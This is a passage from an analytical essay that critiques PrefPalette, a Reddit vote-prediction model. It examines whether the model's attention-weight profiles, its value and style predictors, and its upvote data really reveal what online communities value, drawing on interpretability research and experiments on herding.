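A large contribution has no effect on the model's choice if it is the same for both comments. Suppose a second comment has the same weights as the first and the same products for sarcasm and empathy, but a product of 0.5 for verbosity. Its contributions are 0.15, −0.15 and 0.20. Empathy makes the largest contribution to both scores, but it cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other, and the difference of 0.12 comes entirely from verbosity.

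The text terms may affect the prediction far more than the attributes do. If the text terms already put the second comment ahead by 1.5, the attributes raise its predicted chance of winning only from 82 to 83 per cent. To describe what drives the model's choices, a profile would therefore have to report the attributes' differences in contribution, averaged across pairs of comments, alongside the difference that comes from the text.

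### Weights that have to go somewhere

The weights on a comment sum to one even if none of the attributes is relevant to it. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a model with this constraint cannot reduce all its weights at once. PrefPalette can shrink the attribute mixture through γ, but γ has the same value for every comment.

Research on language models suggests that the spare weight may go to an input that barely affects the output. In these models, attention distributes weight over the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and it often gives much of that weight to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes it to the first token's value vector, the list of numbers that its weight multiplies. This vector is close to zero, so the token can receive a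 large weight and add almost nothing to the output.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is sometimes unavoidable. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. A model whose weights don't have to sum to one can do the task perfectly without a sink.

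PrefPalette spreads its weight over attributes rather than tokens, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But when no attribute helps, the weight can harmlessly go to an attribute whose product hardly varies between comments, because its contribution will mostly cancel. Such an attribute could rank high in many forums while having almost no effect on the predictions. Stimulation's high rank across forums may mean, as Li and colleagues suggest, that engaging content wins votes everywhere, but a sink would produce the same pattern in the weights. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how much stimulation's contribution varies between comments.

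### What training without the attributes does to the weights

PrefPalette's training leaves out the attribute mixture more and more often, so the text representation has to learn whatever the attributes would have supplied. Li and colleagues intend this and write that the model should "internalize" the attribute patterns.

This makes the weights harder to interpret, because the model can learn to reward long comments through the text term alone. A small weight on verbosity might mean that length doesn't affect the score, or that the text term already captures its effect. The largest weights might even go to the attributes that the text representation captures least well.

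When people run the trained model without the nineteen predictors, as Li and colleagues intend, there are no attention weights, so a profile cannot describe how the model makes its predictions. It would help to compare the accuracy of the same trained model with and without the predictors. If the accuracy were equal, the profile would describe a part of the model that adds nothing to its accuracy.

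### How much each group of attributes helps

Li and colleagues did compare models trained with different groups of attributes. The averages and four of the six forums they list are as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

| Forum | No attributes | Nine styles | Ten Schwartz values | All nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| r/humor | 87.3 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
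| r/destiny2 (a video game) | 71.2 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| r/KitchenConfidential (restaurant work) | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 |

On average, the styles alone add 0.8 percentage points to accuracy and the Schwartz values alone add 0.7, but all nineteen attributes together add only 1.2, so the two groups contain some of the same information. Adding the ten values to a model that already has the styles raises accuracy by 0.4 points. This is a small gain, given that the full model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.23 points across three training runs.

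In r/Conservative, values such as tradition and security raise accuracy by 0.9 points. Styles such as formality and sarcasm raise it by the same amount, and using both groups does no better, at least to one decimal place. The model can therefore predict the votes just as well without tradition and security, even though those values might seem obviously important to American conservatives. If a profile gave tradition a large weight there, it would describe one of at least two equally accurate ways to fit the votes. In r/humor, the styles alone do slightly better than all nineteen attributes together.

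These comparisons can't support a ranking of individual attributes, because they add or remove nine or ten at a time. They also don't show that the named attributes cause the improvement. A predictor's hidden state may contain useful information about a comment regardless of what the predictor was trained to predict. A suitable control would use nineteen predictors trained on meaningless labels. If these also raised accuracy to 84.9 per cent, the improvement would have little to do with attributes such as humour or tradition.

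### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers had presented attention weights as explanations for years before *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the practice on models that classify texts and answer questions. Most of these models read a text word by word in both directions, produced a hidden state for each word, and used attention weights to combine these states. The formula for the weights had the same form as PrefPalette's.

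Jain and Wallace first checked whether words with large weights also mattered by other measures, such as how much deleting a word changed the prediction. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, the weights had a correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient measure and 0.30 with the effect of deletion. For posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1.

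Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one scathing film review, the model gave a large weight to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, which emphasised the word "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, strongly negative. A reader who saw only the weights could have explained the same prediction in two incompatible ways. When they shuffled the weights at random, the median change in the prediction was 0.006.

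Shuffling the weights did have large effects when a model detected diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few words there are decisive. The weights also agreed much better with the gradient measure in simple models that processed each word separately (about 0.65 for film reviews). Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arises because a word's hidden state mixes in information from many other words, so a weight on that hidden state is not really a weight on the word. PrefPalette seems vulnerable to the same problem, since all nineteen of its hidden states come from models that process the same whole comment.

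In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be an explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

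They proposed four tests, the simplest of which was to retrain the model with equal weights on every word. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right. They concluded that there is no point in using learned weights to explain anything where equal weights do as well. Another test retrained the model from different random starts to see how much the weights vary without any tampering.

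In the third test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. For diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original model. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered, and a different kind of network could use it.

Finally, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, so the weights weren't unique. But the simpler network usually performed poorly when given the alternative weights, with an F1 of 0.503 for diabetes.

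Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how a model reaches its predictions. A large weight on sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance is plausible given what we know about the forum, but it would be just as plausible if sarcasm had no influence on the model's scores. Its plausibility therefore can't show that it is faithful.

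### Where the debate stands now

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that attention gives a partial but useful signal that researchers have to check by intervening in the model. Papers that use attention as an explanation sometimes make such checks. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention weights as a partial explanation of why a model links particular laws to a case, and tests them by removing the sentences with the largest weights.

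Attention weights can pass such a test. *CVTA* (2026) describes a forecasting model that, like PrefPalette, assigns attention weights to named variables. On medical data, removing the three variables with the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while removing those with the smallest weights had almost no effect. The failure of other models' weights is therefore not enough reason to dismiss PrefPalette's.

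Researchers who compute contributions instead of weights may still need to intervene on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied ArmoRM and Skywork, two reward models (preference models used to train chatbots). Nadaf split each score exactly into the contributions of the model's components, then replaced each component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. The components with the largest contributions were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and the effect of replacement was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These figures are rough because they rest on three pairs of answers per model.

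In a deep network, removing a component changes what later components compute, and they can compensate for the loss. PrefPalette's attribute mixture enters after the last layer, where nothing can compensate for it, so deleting attribute i's term lowers the score by exactly cᵢ. The formula is therefore reliable for the attribute path, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing the comment, because that alters the text representation, the hidden states and the weights all at once.

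### Testing the weights in PrefPalette

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test could easily be applied by retraining PrefPalette with every weight fixed at 1/19 and checking whether accuracy falls below 84.9 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that the learned weighting helps because PrefPalette scores 0.9 points higher than the version that appends attribute scores to the comment. But that version lacks both the learned weighting and the hidden states, so either could account for the difference.

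A stricter test would check whether the profile itself affects accuracy. A researcher could fix the weights in each forum at their published averages, then give r/AskHistorians the averages from r/RoastMe. If accuracy hardly changed, the r/AskHistorians profile would contribute little to the model's accuracy on that forum, even if letting the weights vary from comment to comment improved it.

A researcher could test a single attribute by removing it and measuring how the predictions change, but the result depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled. In the three-attribute example, the mixture adds 0.08 to the score. Deleting verbosity's term lowers this to 0.05, so verbosity seems to help the comment. If the other two weights are then rescaled to sum to one, as in the *CVTA* test, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the mixture adds 0.125. Verbosity now seems to hurt, because its product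 of 0.1 was below the weighted average of 0.16. Kadem and Zheng describe an alternative, replacing a component's output with its average over the dataset, which also avoids putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Kadem and Zheng also warn that removing a component can understate its importance when another component provides the same information. Removing either one changes little, although removing both would change a lot. PrefPalette's training encourages this kind of duplication between the attribute path and the text representation, so removing the verbosity predictor might have no effect on a model that strongly rewards length.

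Editing the comment avoids this problem, because the edit affects the score by both routes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to test explanations of reward models. It takes two answers to a prompt and proposes a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. A language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

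In one example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Removing the direct opening from the better answer lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750. The explanation passed, but the first edit made the answer clear and correct as well as direct. The original had muddled the facts, saying that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly".

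Most explanations failed the test. For the reward model FsfairX, explanations from GPT-4o passed in both directions 35.6 per cent of the time. He and colleagues trained smaller models to write explanations, using the test results as feedback, and the best of these passed 48.4 per cent of the time. An earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed only 21.1 per cent of the time. A score can move in the right direction by luck, so these rates are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures of quality. The low rate for the fixed list is still a reason for caution about attribute-weight profiles, which also depend on a list written in advance.

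Li and colleagues already have most of the material for such a test because Llama rewrote comments to train the attribute predictors. They could score the level 1 and level 5 versions with the trained preference model and average the difference for each forum. The result would show whether raising an attribute raises or lowers the score, and it would include effects that pass through the text representation. Both versions are rewrites, so any general polish that Llama adds should largely cancel out. If verbosity and stimulation had the largest effects in r/AskHistorians, that would directly support the claim that the model relies on them most, provided that each rewrite changes the intended attribute and no others.

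## Do the attribute scores measure what their names say?

Edited comments can show which attributes drive PrefPalette's predictions only if each edit changes the intended attribute and no others. The attribute predictors, the nineteen small models that supply the hidden states, depend on the same condition because they learned to rank comments by attributes such as tradition or humour from Llama's rewrites. If the tradition predictor responds to formal prose instead, a large weight on "tradition" is actually a weight on formal prose, even if the rest of the model works well.

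### Accuracy on generated pairs

Li and colleagues tested each predictor on pairs of rewrites kept out of training, where it had to pick the rewrite with the higher requested level of the attribute. Accuracy ranged from 98.4 per cent for sarcasm in comments to 100 per cent for politeness in posts. Li and colleagues conclude that the predictors can reliably extract attributes from text.

The figures show that the predictors learned their task, but they are weak evidence that the scores measure what their names say, because the same generator produced the training and test pairs. Suppose Llama makes comments more traditional by adding a grandmother and a family recipe. A predictor that has learned to detect mentions of grandmothers will do well on both sets of pairs, but it may miss a real comment that defends an old custom without mentioning relatives. Another generator might express tradition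 through different details. The task is also easier than PrefPalette's task on Reddit, where the two comments in a pair usually come from different people and differ in many ways at once.

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) checked their method, which PrefPalette later narrowly outperformed, against human judgement. Three annotators compared 450 pairs of real comments on formality, supportiveness, sarcasm, politeness and humour. The classifiers' average F1 against these judgements was between 74 and 83 per cent, depending on the topic of the forums. PrefPalette's predictors might do better or worse, because ValueScope used different models, trained on real comments that GPT-4 had labelled. But the gap suggests how far accuracy can fall when classifiers are tested against human judgements. None of the styles tested is one of Schwartz's values, which are probably harder to classify.

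Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate PrefPalette's attributes with human annotations, though they already had some of the data to do so. Four annotators had compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments for stimulation, another 100 for security and another 100 for power. Li and colleagues report how these ratings correlate with votes. Correlating the ratings with the predictors' scores would have directly tested whether those three scores measure what their names say.

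### Five rewrites of one comment

Li and colleagues write that their method ensures that the comments in a pair differ only in the target attribute. Their printed example for supportiveness, the comment about a rarely discussed symptom, shows otherwise:

| Level | Words | Chat abbreviations | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | "u", "ur" | Scolds people for laughing |
| 2 | 36 | None | Complains that nobody talks about the symptom |
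| 3 | 18 | None | States that the symptom is common |
| 4 | 24 | "lol", "def", "imo" | Agrees, and is glad that someone raised it |
| 5 | 49 | "omg", "bc" | Thanks the poster warmly |

Comment length falls by two thirds between levels 1 and 3, then more than doubles. Ranking shorter comments as more supportive would order six of the ten pairs correctly, so length alone can't explain 99 per cent accuracy.

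Tone and agreement are more worrying because they change with the level. From level 1 to level 5, the writer goes from rude to polite, and from rebuking other people in the thread to agreeing with the poster. A predictor of politeness, empathy or agreement could probably order these five comments just as well. PrefPalette has separate predictors for politeness and empathy, so the model may be dividing its weight among three predictors that measure much the same thing.

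The difference between support and agreement matters in r/raisedbynarcissists, where supportiveness has its greatest influence. A member who gently tells a poster that they have misjudged a parent is being supportive without agreeing. If the predictor mostly measures agreement, the profile would describe a forum that rewards people for taking the poster's side.

This is one set of rewrites out of 68,000 for supportiveness, and it may be unusual. But Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found similar side effects in *RATE*, which used rewrites to study reward models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o removed the opening vowel, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o put the vowel back. Anyone who compared the original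 with the first rewrite would have concluded that the vowel lowered the reward by two points, but the two rewrites, both correctly spelled, show that it had no effect.

Reber and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the target attribute's effect on the reward if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute. PrefPalette's training pairs already consist of two rewrites, so habits such as fixing typos should cancel out. The politeness in the supportiveness example will not cancel out, because it rises with the level of supportiveness.

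Park and colleagues also used a Llama model to rewrite comments at five levels. As a different safeguard, they applied automatic filters for fluency and preserved content, which removed 33 per cent of the rewrites. Annotators checked some of the rest and judged that 86 per cent of those had roughly the same content as the original. Li and colleagues describe no such filter for PrefPalette.

They could still measure how much the predictors overlap, with little extra work, by scoring each attribute's rewrites with the other eighteen predictors. If Llama changed only supportiveness, the politeness predictor should order the supportiveness rewrites no better than chance. If it ordered them with 95 per cent accuracy, the two predictors would be nearly indistinguishable on this material. This would be the kind of discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for.

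### How far people agree about values in text

Checking the value predictors against people is also difficult because people often disagree about the values a text expresses. Borenstein and colleagues measured this disagreement when they evaluated their classifier on Reddit. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they chose sets of three posts or comments, one that the classifier rated very likely to express the value, one in the middle and one very unlikely. Three of the researchers ranked each set.

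Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with one another, and the classifier's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with their average. With three items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the classifier did about as well as if it had swapped one neighbouring pair in every set. An ordinary sample of posts would probably have been harder to rank, since the classifier had scored these far apart. It wrongly classified a question about favourite songs to perform live as expressing power, with more than 80 per cent confidence.

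Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a small classifier on about 45,000 sentences labelled by people with nineteen values, a later and finer version of Schwartz's ten. Its F1, averaged over the values, was only 0.29. This figure isn't comparable with PrefPalette's 98.4 per cent, because spotting rare values in single sentences is much harder than ordering two rewrites. But it better indicates how well a small model recognises values in text that people wrote for their own purposes.

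Some of the difficulty lies with the readers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and asked 1,079 people to rate 30 posts each. This produced 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. Each set scored how strongly a post expressed the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. The raters had completed a short training and passed a test on what some of the values meant, but their agreement was still low:

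| What Epstein and colleagues compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained further on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adapted to that person through 25 questions | 0.334 |

One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

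Epstein and colleagues warn that these correlations understate agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each find one value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree about the other seventeen. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the numbers, and it suggests that part of the disagreement is systematic. Adapting the model to each person would not have helped if people differed only through carelessness. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

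PrefPalette gives a comment the same tradition score for every reader, based on how Llama expresses tradition. Random errors in that score would mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of comments, but a consistent difference between how Llama expresses tradition and how a community's members understand it would not. To claim that the members of r/2meirl4meirl reward tradition, a researcher has to know that those members see tradition in the comments with high tradition scores.

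### Mentioning a value and endorsing it

Even a score that everyone agreed on could measure the wrong thing, since people can bring up a value to reject it. Borenstein and colleagues told their annotators that "I never went to church" expresses tradition, even though the sentence contradicts that value. By that standard, r/atheism is one of the forums that express tradition most. Using a separate stance model, they found a negative stance towards tradition there and, more surprisingly, in r/religion.

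Stance is difficult to judge too. Two annotators labelled 20 posts or comments for each value as positive, negative or neither. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.77 for both hedonism and stimulation, 0.67 for tradition and −0.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance. The figures for individual values are rough because each is based on only 20 items. The annotators later settled their disagreements by discussion, and the stance model reached an F1 of 0.72 against the agreed labels.

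It is unclear whether PrefPalette's value scores measure how far a comment endorses a value or how strongly the value features in it. In the supportiveness example, level 1 is hostile and level 3 is neutral, so the scale runs from opposition to endorsement. If the tradition scale works the same way, an attack on tradition gets a low score and an unrelated comment gets a middle one. If level 1 instead means that tradition is absent, an attack and a defence could both score high.

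In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to rate the values in people's private chats from 1 (the person expresses the opposite of the value) to 5 (the person strongly demonstrates it). The model could also return "no data". In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. PrefPalette's predictors have no such option, so even a comment about changing a bicycle tyre gets a score for tradition.

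### Schwartz's circle as a test

Schwartz's theory also provides a test that needs no human labels. It arranges the ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and opposite ones conflict. For example, people who want novelty often want pleasure too, and tend to find it harder to put conformity first. If PrefPalette's ten value predictors measure these values, their scores on real comments should correlate positively for neighbours and less strongly, or negatively, for values further apart.

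Koo and colleagues ran this test on the chats of 18 people. The average correlation fell steadily with distance round the circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites. Some overlap between neighbours is normal even in questionnaires. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that items in a standard 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values each correlate with 2.62 values on average. A high correlation between PrefPalette's scores for tradition and conformity, which are neighbours, would therefore not be a concern, but an equally high one between tradition and stimulation would be.

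A researcher should also check that Schwartz's order fits better than other orders. Yeste and Rosso added a training penalty for predicting values far from the correct ones on the circle. The penalty reduced such errors slightly, but one based on a randomly shuffled circle worked just as well. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, few enough for a computer to compare Schwartz's with all of them.

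Passing the test would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the circle may come from the language model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds that a language model's internal directions for the ten values form a pattern consistent with Schwartz's circle. Llama may have a similar structure and reproduce it in its rewrites, regardless of what Reddit's members value. Koo and colleagues' result has the same weakness, since they prompted the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory.

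A failure to match Schwartz's circle would be more informative than a match, but not decisive. Schwartz derived the circle from people's priorities, whereas a single comment about surveillance can easily discuss both security and freedom. Scores that track mentions might therefore not fit the circle even if they were accurate.

The test requires still more care with published profiles. The two largest weights in r/femalefashionadvice are on hedonism and tradition, which are exact opposites on the circle. A forum that rewarded hedonism and penalised tradition could give both a large weight, as the theory would lead us to expect, so this result isn't necessarily a failure. The weights also have a fixed total, which distorts their correlations. If nineteen weights vary equally, their correlations must average −1/18, or about −0.06, even if no values conflict. It would be better to run the test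 on signed contributions across many forums.

### Whether a name means the same thing in every forum

Comparing forums requires measurement invariance, which means that a score must measure the same thing in each forum. PrefPalette uses the same nineteen predictors for all 680 forums. In r/RoastMe, where directness has the largest weight, a direct comment is a blunt insult to someone who asked for one. In r/AskHistorians, which has the smallest weight on directness of the forums compared, a direct comment is more likely to be an answer without much background. Both comments might score 0.9 for directness, but their readers would be reacting to very different things. Humour could vary in the same way, from mocking a stranger's appearance to making a dry aside about history.

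Park and colleagues trained separate classifiers for forums on gender, politics, science and finance. Their annotators' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three people, also varied between these topics:

| Style | Gender forums | Science forums | Politics forums | Finance forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Humour | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
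| Politeness | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sarcasm | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Formality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Agreement on supportiveness was much higher in the gender and science forums than in the finance ones. Agreement also depends on how much the sampled comments differed, so the table doesn't prove that the word's meaning changes between forums. It does suggest that a predictor that works well on one kind of forum needs a separate check on another.

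Groups of readers can also differ in which values they see in a post. In Epstein and colleagues' study, Republicans were more likely to rate a post as expressing hedonism, stimulation or humility. If members of r/Conservative and r/democrats see stimulation in different comments, one stimulation score cannot match both groups' perceptions.

The attention formula could make differences in what people write look like differences in what they prefer. If blunt comments tend to produce higher relevance numbers for directness, r/RoastMe will get a large weight on directness because its comments are blunt, even if bluntness has no effect on the votes. Park and colleagues noticed that styles vary widely between forums, with mostly sarcastic comments in r/shittyaskscience and mostly serious ones in r/askscience. This was one reason they compared rewrites of the same comment rather than the original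 comments.

To test invariance, a researcher could ask members of r/RoastMe and r/AskHistorians to rate comments from their own forum for directness. The predictor should give about the same score to comments that the two groups rate as equally direct. Having both groups also rate a shared set of comments would help show whether they use the rating scale the same way.

### Do the names matter if the scores predict votes?

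The names may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast votes, since the attributes make PrefPalette slightly more accurate whatever the predictors respond to. A profile can still describe what predicts votes if the names are treated only as tags. "Predictor 17 helps to forecast votes in r/2meirl4meirl" can be true even if nobody knows what predictor 17 detects, and so can the claim that the model relies on predictor 17.

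The reply fails once the tag has its ordinary meaning. "Traditional comments tend to win" is still a claim about prediction, but it would be false if predictor 17 detected repeated phrases and comments that people recognise as traditional did no better than others. The claims that members reward or value tradition depend even more on the name being accurate, as does much of the practical use of a profile. If a company read that r/2meirl4meirl prioritises tradition and instructed its chatbot to show more respect for custom, it would be relying on the attribute's name, and PrefPalette's accuracy would be no reason to expect the forum's members to like the result.

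## Do votes and ratings record what a group values?

Even if PrefPalette's predictors detected humour and tradition perfectly, and its weights accurately described how it predicts votes, a profile would reflect a community's priorities only to the extent that votes do.

### The case for votes

Votes have some advantages over questionnaires. Nobody asks Reddit users to describe their tastes when they vote, so they have less reason to give a respectable answer. Most users are anonymous, so upvoting a crude joke does little harm to their reputations. Votes are also plentiful, and people cast them on comments they come across in their ordinary reading.

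People can also misjudge what influences them. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, describe a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their votes. Experiments on Reddit and a similar site found a considerable effect, so observing people's votes revealed more about this influence than asking them did.

Individual votes have these advantages, but PrefPalette learns from vote totals. Li and colleagues treat one comment as preferred to another if it has more votes, and they mention no minimum margin or adjustment for the number of readers. Perhaps nobody compared the two comments. Suppose 1,000 people see comment A and 5 per cent of them upvote it, while 200 people see comment B and 15 per cent upvote it. If nobody downvotes either, A wins by 50 votes to 30, although B's readers were three times as likely to upvote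 it. Totals also don't show how much voters disagreed, since a score of 30 can come from 30 upvotes or from 500 upvotes and 470 downvotes.

### Who sees a comment, and when

Reddit's design makes such differences in readership common. Glenski and Weninger explain that the site ranks comments by their scores relative to other replies at the same level and, by default, displays only the top 200. Popular posts often receive thousands of comments, so a comment that gets few early votes may rank too low to be seen by the time most readers arrive.

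The time of posting matters for the same reason. Two sets of results show how much accuracy improves when a model receives this information:

| Data | Information added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Timing | 80.9% | 83.7% | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Nineteen attributes | 83.7% | 84.9% | 1.2 |
| Li and colleagues, January 2023 | Timing | 56.2% | 68.0% | 11.8 |
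| Li and colleagues, January 2023 | Nineteen attributes | 68.0% | 69.3% | 1.3 |
| Park and colleagues, 13 forums | Post, in addition to the comment | 61.7% | 66.1% | 4.4 |
| Park and colleagues, 13 forums | Timing | 66.1% | 73.9% | 7.8 |
| Park and colleagues, 13 forums | Author | 73.9% | 73.5% | −0.4 |

Timing improves accuracy more than the attributes do in both years. On the newer comments, a model without timing does little better than guessing. The effect can be even larger in a single forum, such as r/AskWomen, where Park and colleagues found that timing raised accuracy from 66.3 to 80.8 per cent.

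However, this comparison puts the attributes at a disadvantage, because the predictors compute them from text that the model already has, whereas the time of posting is new information. If the model could already recognise jokes from the text, a humour attribute would add nothing to its accuracy, however much members cared about humour. The table is good evidence that timing affects votes, but it can't show whether timing affects them more than a comment's content does.

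The time when an answer is posted can distort a profile if it is related to an attribute such as length. A long, well-researched answer on r/AskHistorians may take hours to write, and many readers may have left by the time it appears. Long answers would then get fewer votes because they were posted late, and a model without timestamps would underestimate how much members like them.

It therefore matters whether PrefPalette receives timestamps. Li and colleagues mention only the post and the comment as the model's input, but their results suggest that it receives timing too. Without attributes, their model has an average accuracy of 83.7 per cent, the same as ValueScope, which does use timing. The two also match in r/unpopularopinion, at 69.0 per cent. Li and colleagues also suggest that timing helps explain why ValueScope and both versions of PrefPalette lose less accuracy on newer comments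 than Dialog-RPT does.

If this is right, the attributes add 1.2 points beyond whatever timing contributes. That is reassuring because the model can allow for a comment's lateness when it learns how length relates to votes. But a timestamp doesn't record how many people saw a comment or what score it had at the time.

### What earlier votes do to later ones

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a comment's displayed score changes how people vote. They ran a five-month experiment on a news site they could not name, which Aral told MIT News worked similarly to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 received the upvote and 1,942 the downvote.

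Comments received planted votes at random, so differences in quality could not explain the results. The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a comment without a planted vote. Comments with planted upvotes ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, apparently because users wanted to correct an unfair score. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive but not statistically significant.

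This copying of earlier votes, or herding, also varied by topic. MIT News reports that planted upvotes led to further upvotes for stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, fun or general news. Two forums' vote totals could therefore differ partly because readers in one copy earlier votes more than readers in the other.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment, concludes that changes of opinion were at least a significant part of the planted upvote's effect. Taylor says that the researchers found little evidence that a planted upvote attracted more generous voters, and that the same groups of users gave a different proportion of upvotes when they saw a planted vote. A total of 100 upvotes therefore doesn't represent 100 independent judgements, because later votes are partly responses to earlier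 ones.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, from September 2013 to January 2014. A program planted upvotes and downvotes at random on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, leaving about a third of them untouched, and checked the scores four days later. After subtracting the planted votes, they found these changes in average scores:

| Planted vote | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
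| Upvote | 11.02% higher | No significant increase |
| Downvote | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |

On Reddit, a single downvote lowered a comment's score lastingly, whereas users of the other site corrected it. Reddit's ranking may explain the difference, because a downvote can move a comment down the page, where fewer people see it. If so, some of the 37.4 per cent is due to fewer people seeing the comments, not to a change in what readers thought of them.

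A few comments with very high scores can also shift the averages, and the program took its comments from posts that were rising quickly, so the exact percentages may not apply to an ordinary thread. However, a test that compared the whole distributions of scores did find an increase for comments with planted upvotes. Both experiments show that one early vote can change a comment's final score. Li and colleagues mention no minimum margin, so such a change could reverse which of two comments counts as preferred.

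This doesn't necessarily bias a profile. If early luck falls equally on long and short comments, it will mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. The problem is greater if early voters have different tastes from later ones. Suppose the first readers of a thread especially enjoy jokes. Their upvotes move the jokes up the page, where later readers see them more often and with high scores attached. The totals would then exaggerate how much the whole community likes humour.

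Herding may also be weaker where people can judge quality for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016) describes an experiment with ratings on a video-on-demand service and tentatively suggests that ratings resist herding better when consumers have enough outside information about a product. A Reddit reader can tell whether a joke is funny without looking at its score, but judging an answer about Roman roads is harder, so votes on r/AskHistorians might depend more on earlier votes.

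### Who votes, and what moderators remove

Most people who read a comment don't vote on it. UPI (2013) reports that users viewed the comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, or about three ratings per hundred views. This low rate matters little if voters and non-voters have the same tastes, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether they do.

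Voters may not be members of the group. Any registered user can vote on a post, and Park and colleagues note that some political forums have rules against "brigading", in which outsiders arrive together to vote. A profile of r/Conservative could therefore include the preferences of people who visit to disagree.

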